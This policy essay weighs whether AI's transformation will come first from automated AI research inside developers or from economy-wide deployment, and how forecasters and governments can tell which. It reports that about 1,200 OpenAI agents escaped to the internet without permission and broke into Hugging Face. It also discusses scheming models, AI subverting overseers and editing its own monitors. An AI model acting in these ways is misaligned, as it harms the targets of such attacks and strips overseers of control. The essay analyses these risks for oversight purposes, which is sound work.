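# Setting AI safety and governance priorities when change may come from automated research or from wide deployment

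## The two routes by which AI could transform society

Artificial intelligence (AI) could transform society by two main routes. In the first, AI takes over more and more of the AI research at the few companies that build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each system helps to build a better one, and capability rises much faster than before. In the second, organisations across the rest of the economy, such as hospitals, law firms, factories and government offices, adopt AI and reorganise around it. Both are already under way to some degree, but people disagree about which will matter most and soonest. Those who hold the research-led view expect AI's largest effects to come first from automating AI research inside developers, while those who hold the deployment-led view expect them to come from AI's use across the whole economy.

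Which view is right affects where to direct limited staff, money and time. A government that can recruit fifty AI specialists this year could send them to inspect how developers run their automated research, or divide them among the labour ministry, the tax authority and the regulators of medicine and finance. A foundation faces the same choice with its grants, and a legislature with the few weeks it can give to AI. If the research-led view is right, the specialists should work on inspecting developers, because AI could suddenly advance faster than ordinary lawmaking can respond. Most of them would be wasted there if the deployment-led view is right, since benefit and harm arise where people use the systems, and the institutions in those places take years to build.

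### How AI research could speed itself up

Developers improve AI by writing code, running experiments on large clusters of chips and keeping what works. An AI system that can do part of this work helps them get more done, and the results go into the next system, which can do a larger part, and faster. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each AI system does much of the work of building a more capable successor. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid growth in capability that such a loop might drive. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, found that some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any feedback from AI into AI development, while others apply it only to a fully autonomous process.

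In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on software because a developer can use better software for further research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They also estimate how large an automated research and development (R&D) staff could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. A model needs about half a million tokens to do a day's worth of human research, which implies about 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands of people. The estimate assumes AI that is as good as human experts and costs no more to run than today's systems.

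Whether such a workforce would set off an explosion depends on a contest. More researchers push progress up, while each further improvement gets harder to find, as it has in computer chips, farming and drug development. Economists measure both forces with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output that follows a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.6, for example, 10% more of the input brings roughly 6% more output. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the research labour that improves it. Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of growth, given here without its constant:

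dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new discoveries with respect to research labour, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, research labour E grows in step with the software level A, because better software means more or better AI researchers on the same chips. The growth rate of A then rises only if λ is larger than β, so that the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but its growth rate falls.

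In 2025, Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages behind those values that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the next would take 3.4 and the one after that 2.6. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times faster than now.

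These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by the number of people publishing papers, which is a crude proxy. Their data also come from years when developers were buying far more chips, so the estimates may credit better ideas with some progress that came from hardware, which would make r too high. On the other hand, most estimates leave out the improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill warned that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realise.

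### What could stop the loop

The equation includes only labour and ideas, and the most serious objection is that it omits the computing power, or "compute", needed to test ideas. If the stock of chips stays fixed, a million extra researchers may add little because they have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for missing experiments without limit, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input caps progress.

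Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett took the pessimistic side in Epoch AI's 2025 *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They note that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7, and that the same figure in AI research would end a software-only loop before it delivered a tenfold gain. In the usual production function, with equal weight on researchers and compute, an elasticity of 0.7 means that even unlimited researchers could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips only about fivefold. But putting four-fifths of the weight on researchers raises that ceiling above fortyfold.

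Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute and labour can replace each other in AI research and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, the two substitute easily. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and there compute and labour do not substitute well enough for an intelligence explosion. Nobody outside the developers knows which model is closer to the truth. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, though researchers already extrapolate from small runs with some success and could get better at it.

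Compute is one of several limits on how fast automated research can advance AI. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace past 2028, although in mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own checked attempts. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and faster researchers cannot simply skip them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between two effects of better AI systems. They provide more AI researchers for the same compute, and they reduce the share of research tasks that only humans can perform. Because research tasks depend on one another, adding many AI researchers helps little while an essential step still requires a human.

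At present that step is mostly judgement about which problems to work on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) responds that paradigm-changing ideas arrive years apart and that most progress between them is incremental, which AI now does well. Research taste might also be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the point about incremental progress does not depend on trusting the company.

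All these estimates of r concern full automation. For today's partial automation, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply the elasticities around the loop and check whether the product exceeds 1. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself if one extra point on a composite index of AI capability raised research productivity by 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since early 2025 is 9%. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% is based on a fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff self-reported, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It is also an average over a period in which the tools improved enormously, so it is a poor guide to the newest systems. Even if the loop is too weak to sustain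 itself today, it could pass the threshold as automation becomes more complete.

### How AI spreads through an economy

The fullest account of the deployment-led route is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use grows. For a disruptive technology, it can require new norms, laws and ways of organising firms.

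Their main example is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread but barely affected measured productivity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept the gears and belts that carried power through the building, which gained them little. The benefits came once owners realised that electricity can deliver power wherever a machine needs it, and laid out the factory around the production line. They also had to hire, train and manage workers differently. Narayanan retold the story to a conference of AI researchers in July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, to warn against expecting AI agents to slot into existing jobs. He says the corresponding reorganisation has not really begun even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

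Diffusion is often slow because the mistakes an AI system needs to learn from can do harm. An AI system can master chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because nobody could let an unreliable car practise freely on public roads. In hospitals, a tool for predicting sepsis made by Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was in effect relying on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

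Faster research would not change most of these limits. A new drug would still need clinical trials, which can take ten to fifteen years. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, therefore maintain that even AI that improves itself would be a normal technology. They argue that society has many chances to shape the outcome between a gain in capability and its effects, and should build resilience at that stage.

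*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every good requires many complementary tasks, and the slowest of them, the "weak links", hold back the rest. Even when research itself is automated, output in the model is only 4% above its previous path by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The precise figures deserve little weight because the paper is a preliminary draft and uses ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly past tasks moved from people to machines. The weak-link mechanism deserves more weight, and it also limits automated AI research when some step still needs a human.

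### Is research or ordinary work worth more?

Change could also be fast and disruptive under the deployment-led view. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to eventually raise economic growth to perhaps ten times today's rate or more. They disagree with the research-led view about the source of that growth, and their argument begins with the historical record.

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Privately and publicly funded R&D each contributed about 0.2 percentage points a year, together around 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The United States also spends more on capital than on private R&D, about $5 trillion a year compared with $1 trillion.

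Labour has a much larger effect on output than R&D does. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is about 0.6, around five times what Erdil and Barnett infer for R&D, and employers spend about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. On this reasoning, anyone who wants to create economic value with AI should automate ordinary work, because that is what the economy spends most on. Even if research caused all the growth that labour and capital leave unexplained, the R&D elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI's impact will be highly visible and spread across many occupations, with waves of disruption and a shift in public opinion well before any explosive progress in science.

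A good reply is that those statistics cover an economy in which research produced better seeds, engines and medicines, none of which could do research, whereas AI research could produce researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that, with full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years, an expansion that took the human research workforce of the United States seven decades. Past average returns are weak evidence about a process with that kind of feedback. Erdil and Barnett anticipated this objection. They accept that a runaway software loop would be about as likely as not if research effort were the only input, but they are sceptical because research also needs experiments. Their historical figures therefore support their case less than they first seem to, and the disagreement returns to how far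 thought can substitute for compute.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that research will be among the first jobs that AI automates. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of a medical scientist's fourteen tasks, and for only one of the five most important. But medical science is a poor stand-in for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers and gives quick, measurable results. The companies that do AI research also have strong incentives to automate it and keep detailed records of how they do it. Since 2025, AI has also gained much of the persistence on long tasks that Erdil and Barnett thought it lacked, starting with software tasks.

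Another problem with using economic value to set priorities is that a lead in offensive hacking or weapons research may decide a conflict between states while barely affecting national income. Erdil and Barnett's argument is strong on questions about income and employment, such as where jobs will change and where a tax authority should look, but it gives much less guidance on where a loss of control might begin.

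### Three questions that often get merged

People arguing about the two routes tend to conflate three questions: where capability gains arise, where their effects first appear, and who controls the systems. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other two.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. The research loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI progress could accelerate for some time on coding, mathematics and other easily checked tasks with little effect on most of the economy. Narayanan makes much the same distinction in the 2026 lecture, arguing that a company may achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory without putting people out of work.

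But AI can also affect the outside world before its developer releases it. In 2026, during internal tests of their hacking ability, about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If risk arises at deployment, as Narayanan and Kapoor hold, then deployment has to include internal deployment, a developer's use of AI within its own company. Much of the regulation that suits the deployment-led view would not cover such a case, because it applies to products and their users.

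Neither route determines who will control AI. Millions of firms may use AI while one supplier sets its price and decides what it will do. The *Normal Technology* essay itself considers an AI agent that runs almost every consumer device, and treats the concentration of power as a bigger problem than an accident the agent might cause. A developer that makes a breakthrough may not gain lasting control if rivals catch up quickly. A funder worried about concentrated power therefore has reason to work on both routes, whatever its view of where capability comes from.

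The two routes also reinforce each other. Developers spend customers' payments on chips, use the chips to run more experiments, and attract more customers with the better systems that result. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already operates within single companies, though investors' expectations still finance most of what developers spend. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the technological and economic loops together. In its simulation, full automation of software research plus just 5% automation in other sectors leads within six years to a singularity, or growth without limit. No real economy could reach that point, but the result indicates an extreme acceleration. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti also include automated research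 in their model, but they get a slow acceleration because they calibrate the model to the historical record. Much of the difference between the two forecasts comes from different assumptions about whether AI will automate tasks faster than earlier machines did.

Automated research can also depend on wide deployment. If chips are the bottleneck, the research loop cannot go far until AI spreads through the factories and power systems that supply them, and the politics of deployment can then slow research. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least twenty US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI capability might also stop improving while use keeps growing. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely but expects major changes even if capability stayed at its mid-2026 level.

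Few people in this debate would spend everything on one route. They disagree over what should come first.

| | Research-led view | Deployment-led view |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Knowledge of automated research and internal deployment, before any release | Checks on AI in use, by the regulators of each sector |
| Power | One developer or state pulling far ahead of every other | A few owners of widely used systems gaining income and influence at others' expense |
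| Policy leverage | A handful of developers and their data centres, before the loop gathers speed | Employers, regulators, courts and public services, over years of adoption |

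## Telling which route is under way

The two views lead to different predictions, and people who don't work for AI developers can already check some of them. A ministry or foundation can therefore forecast which route change will take and revise that forecast as evidence arrives.

### A routine for revising the forecast

A forecast needs a question that can be settled later. One such question is whether, by the end of 2029, AI's largest effects will have come from automated research inside developers or from use across the economy. The forecaster answers with a probability, and a named panel judges the outcome. This question is better than "Is AI a normal technology?", which leaves too much room for argument afterwards.

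The forecaster then picks a few indicators and, before the next figures come out, writes down how likely each result would be under each view. The estimates have to come first because either side can explain almost any result in hindsight. If the pace of AI progress doubles, one reader may take that as the start of an intelligence explosion while another attributes it to a good year for programming tools. When the figures arrive, the forecaster checks who produced them and how, adjusts the probability and sets the date of the next review. A review every three months is reasonable at the present pace, with an extra one after a major release or incident.

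Suppose a forecaster starts at even odds, and an outside evaluator is about to report whether progress at a leading developer has doubled. The forecaster judges that a reported doubling has a probability of 0.6 if the research-led view is right and 0.3 if the deployment-led view is right. (These numbers are invented.) The evaluator reports a doubling. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the research-led view becomes

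(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 67%

Because 0.6 is twice 0.3, even odds become two to one, or 67%. Doubling the odds again for a second report drawn from the same data would be a mistake, and would raise the forecast to 80%. Doubts about the source also weaken the update. Suppose there is an even chance that the measured doubling is an artefact of the test, and that such an artefact would appear with probability 0.6 on either view. The 0.3 then rises to 0.45, and the forecast falls from 67% to 57%.

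For a review in early 2027, the written predictions might look like this:

| Indicator | Research-led view predicts | Deployment-led view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of capability gains at a developer | Each half-year faster than the last, without faster growth in compute | Occasional jumps, then a steady pace |
| Division of research work | AI begins to choose experiments as well as run them | AI writes the code and people still choose |
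| Developers' use of their own chips | A growing share for automated research | A growing share for customers |
| Work in other sectors | Little change before research is largely automated | More hours affected and more processes redesigned, year after year |

### From delegated tasks to automated research

Anthropic has published a chart of how far AI has taken over the company's research. Narayanan responded in a September 2026 Substack note, arguing that delegating tasks to AI, automating a whole process, speeding up progress and setting off an intelligence explosion are four different things. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude, the company's AI, would lead its research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.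 Todd's extrapolation assumes that the later of Narayanan's four steps follow from the earlier ones, so each step needs its own evidence.

Delegating coding to AI is well established. AI generates half of the new code at Google, according to figures collected in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much research it does. Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view of Anthropic's code output in the second quarter of 2026, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only so far. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, and needs both in fixed proportion. If coding becomes instant, the researcher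 can spend the whole day on the other work, and so gets twice as much done and writes twice as much code. Code output far above that limit means either that researchers have found a way round the bottleneck or that they now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before.

Judging whether a whole process is automated requires a list of its parts. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt, modelled on O\*NET, the database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks. O\*NET itself is too coarse for this purpose. For example, one of its tasks for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI lists more than sixty tasks in six categories, some as specific as watching a training run and catching faults as they appear. It rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with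 little or no human involvement). A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task and a person makes the decisions. A 4 means AI completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the result.

A forecaster could track the share of tasks on Epoch AI's list rated 4 or above, especially those that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. Epoch AI separated these out because people disagree about how soon AI will do them. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and the list describes how people do research now. An automated laboratory might skip some of the tasks, such as writing memos for colleagues, and work in ways that the list omits.

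Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that capture more of what happens in practice. Some concern the extent of automation:

- how researchers divide their time
- how many researchers a company employs
- how it distributes its compute
- what share of research spending goes on capital instead of labour

Other measures concern oversight: how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it has permission to do, how many errors human reviewers miss, and how often AI systems subvert the people in charge of them. These measures are meant to estimate the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could shrink the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, or widen it, by producing more code and decisions than the remaining staff can check.

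Each metric is ambiguous by itself. The capital share rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when chips become more expensive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, the combination is cause for alarm, even though either change alone might be harmless. Outsiders can already estimate headcount and the distribution of compute from public sources, but they depend on the developers for most of the other metrics.

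### How much faster progress has become

The most detailed outside evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

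The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), also reports that in METR's checks the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of analysing the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this lower figure may arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

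METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure, and two critics have offered other explanations.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models are trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody at the time attributed the speedup to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed a year later in much the same way, so this may be the same gain arriving late. That would help explain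 why the figure for all developers is lower. This account fits METR's view of late 2025 reasonably well. The main disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since then, where METR relies on evidence that is not public.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI sped up the researchers, but adds that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI makes research labour four times as productive and the company quadruples research compute to match, the labour gain multiplies progress by about 2.1 and the added compute multiplies it by about 1.9. Once the extra compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

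Tadepalli's accounting is more useful for predicting what happens next. If much of the speed-up came from buying chips, it will fade when the company cannot keep buying them so fast. This holds even if the company bought the chips because AI made them useful, which would arguably make the whole gain due to AI.

A second measurement comes from OpenAI. Before a language model learns anything else, its developer trains it to predict the next token in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. The standard measure of success is the loss, or log-perplexity:

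loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token)

Here p(token) is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, and N is the number of tokens. Better predictions mean a lower loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published this figure for the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed it as a shared measure of progress.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

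This striking change could have happened without any help from automated research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the break coincides with a model its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, which gw treats as the default explanation, the company would have been catching up by using compute it could not previously use well. The old trend was certainly unusually flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all its progress came from later stages of training.

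Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes a related point for Anthropic, that the loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. According to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's own loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and two broad capability indexes, from Epoch AI and METR, show no break to match OpenAI's. In a research note of 5 December, METR staff hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, so that benchmark scores can rise while the loss barely moves, and the reverse.

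There is good evidence that progress was faster in 2026, but weaker evidence that automation caused most of the speedup. METR's judgement deserves weight because its staff saw data that the critics did not, but forecasters should still treat the 80% figure as one informed opinion.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A faster pace alone is not an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the feedback loop stage by stage. In the first stage, a more capable model supplies more research labour. Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for this stage, because a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.

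They provide less evidence about the second stage, where a shortage of compute for experiments might stop extra labour from helping. Research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views of it, but the limit could still apply a little later. Davidson therefore shifted strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

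*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and its interviewees described only "signs of life". So even the second of Narayanan's four steps, automating the process, is incomplete at a company where progress is already twice as fast.

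The shape of the progress curve is the most useful thing to watch. A one-off gain, such as a new training method or better tools, makes the line steeper once and leaves it straight. A self-reinforcing loop would keep making it steeper. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's scores look roughly straight both before and after late 2025, though the data are sparse and noisy. If the pace in mid-2027 is still about twice the old one, the evidence for an explosion will be weaker. If it has reached three or four times the old pace without faster growth in compute, the case for the research-led view will be much stronger.

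### Use across the economy

The share of people or firms that have adopted AI is the usual measure of wide deployment, but a poor one, because it counts a firm that bought ten licences and never used them the same as one that runs its whole business on AI. Better measures are how intensively people use AI, how many working hours it affects, and whether organisations have redesigned their processes around it.

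Intensity is the easiest to find data on. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 47% of developers used AI tools daily. Daily use is a better sign of intensity than having tried a tool once, but programmers are far ahead of most occupations. The computing capacity available to run AI sets a rough upper limit on use across the whole economy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity can therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Spending on compute is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

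None of these growth rates shows which route is under way, because a developer can use the same chips to serve customers or to run its own experiments. The share of its chips that goes to each use would be among the most informative figures a developer could publish.

Wide adoption of AI may affect only a small share of working hours. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of workers use AI for a tenth of their working time, and that it cuts the time those tasks take by a quarter. The saving is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 1% of all hours worked. If adoption doubled to 80% and nothing else changed, the saving would rise to 2%, but if the same 40% used AI for half their working time, it would rise to 5%. A labour ministry that asks only who uses AI would miss the larger change, so it should also ask workers how many hours they use it and for which tasks.

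Redesign matters most for the deployment-led view, because the gains from electricity came from redesigning work. An insurer that gives every claims handler a chatbot has adopted AI, but it hasn't redesigned the process as it would by letting AI settle small claims and moving its staff to disputed ones. An outsider could see that redesign in job descriptions, approval rules and the number of people who handle each claim. Such data are scarce in 2026, and the best evidence is still expert judgement, such as Narayanan's on software engineering. Employment studies can't fill the gap, because a firm can change how people work long before it changes how many it employs.

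If hours and redesign climb steadily while the pace of research levels off, that would support the deployment-led view. If hours and redesign barely change, that would be only weak evidence for the research-led view, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion in the early years.

### Errors in the figures, and how to notice them

Much of the evidence on research automation comes from asking researchers how much AI helps them, and their answers are unreliable. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR found that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which METR could notice because it had access to non-public material behind the summary. Readers without such access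 can at least check whether a survey reports the number of respondents, the exact wording and how blanks were treated, and can give it less weight if it doesn't.

Another check works backwards from measured progress. Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about twelve times as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, asks how large the productivity gain would have to be for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software accounted for between half and two-thirds of earlier progress and compute growth did not change, software would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, though Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiments matter equally in producing better software, labour has to grow by the square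 of that factor, or about 4 to 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, the figure rises to roughly 10.

That is close to what the staff report, but the match depends on Cotra's assumption that experimental compute did not rise above the old trend. If it had doubled relative to that trend, as Tadepalli's argument would allow, the range of 4 to 9 would fall to 2 to 4.5, and the staff would be overestimating their gain.

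The choice of benchmarks and models can also affect whether progress appears to speed up. When Epoch AI looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, it found one on three of its four measures. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused their training on that kind of task. Broad progress should also show up on tests that developers haven't trained for, so a speed-up that appears only on the kinds of test they focus on is probably narrower than it looks.

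dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph for Anthropic with different selections of models. One version fits the data well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That is still an acceleration, but a smaller one than 1.9. By contrast, Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it harder to explain everything by one jump. Anyone who publishes an acceleration should show how it changes when they drop a model or a test, as METR did.

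Benchmarks can also hide an acceleration, because scores cannot rise much further once models answer nearly every question correctly. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to that point, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found it increasingly difficult to measure the research abilities of public models. When scores level off near the top of a test, evaluators should therefore try a harder one before reporting a slowdown.

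Redaction is harder to correct for, because the reader does not know what is missing. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but not most of the grounds for the 80%. An earlier case shows how a public summary can differ from the private one. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2", which a reader could easily have taken to mean 1.3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

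Outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions and could publish a review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. An assessment without such a statement deserves less trust than one that admits large gaps.

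## Finding out what happens inside AI developers

METR could correct Anthropic's public account of its research speed only because the company had let METR's staff in, which no law required. Most disclosure about AI happens around a model's release. Outside evaluators test the model in the weeks before, and the developer publishes a system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Regulators take an interest once the model has users. If only the developer's own staff use a system, there may never be a system card, outside testing or attention from regulators.

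The strongest systems start out unreleased. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. The models behind the break-in at Hugging Face were also unreleased.

This gap matters most on the research-led view. A loop of automated research can run entirely on internal systems, and a developer that is ahead may prefer to keep its best system for its own researchers instead of selling access to rivals. By the time a release triggers the rules, the developer may already have built the successor. The gap is less worrying on the deployment-led view, because the systems that matter are at work in banks and hospitals, where customers, journalists and courts can notice harm. On that view, a regulator who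 first hears of a model on release day still has years to act.

### Proposals for governing internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) contains the first detailed proposals. Most of the team work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The proposals cover only highly advanced systems with broad abilities. The team's main technical worry is "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while doing the company's research.

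They want developers to extend their safety policies to internal use, and to test a system for scheming before staff start using it. Written rules would determine who may use the system and under what conditions, with tiers of access and possibly security clearances. A new board and a new team inside the company would supervise these decisions and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also write a system card before internal use begins and share it with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. Companies and governments would agree on emergency plans in case the other measures fail.

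The model for this is the regulation of dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where some controls apply before a product reaches customers. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for openness. But three of the five measures leave the company supervising itself, and a board that answers to the chief executive may struggle to stop a project the chief executive wants. Stix and colleagues say they addressed companies because of the report's scope, and that they are not judging where it would be best to intervene.

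### What an outsider needs to know

Anyone trying to oversee automated research from outside needs to know at least the following:

- **Systems:** which models exist, including those still in training, and how far they exceed the best public ones.
- **Uses:** how much of the company's research they do, and whether they work on safety tests and monitoring as well as on new models.
- **Permissions:** whether they can reach the internet, change training code, start large experiments or edit the software that monitors them.
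- **Incidents:** what they have done without permission, including attempts that failed.
- **Pace:** how fast capability is rising, with internal models included.

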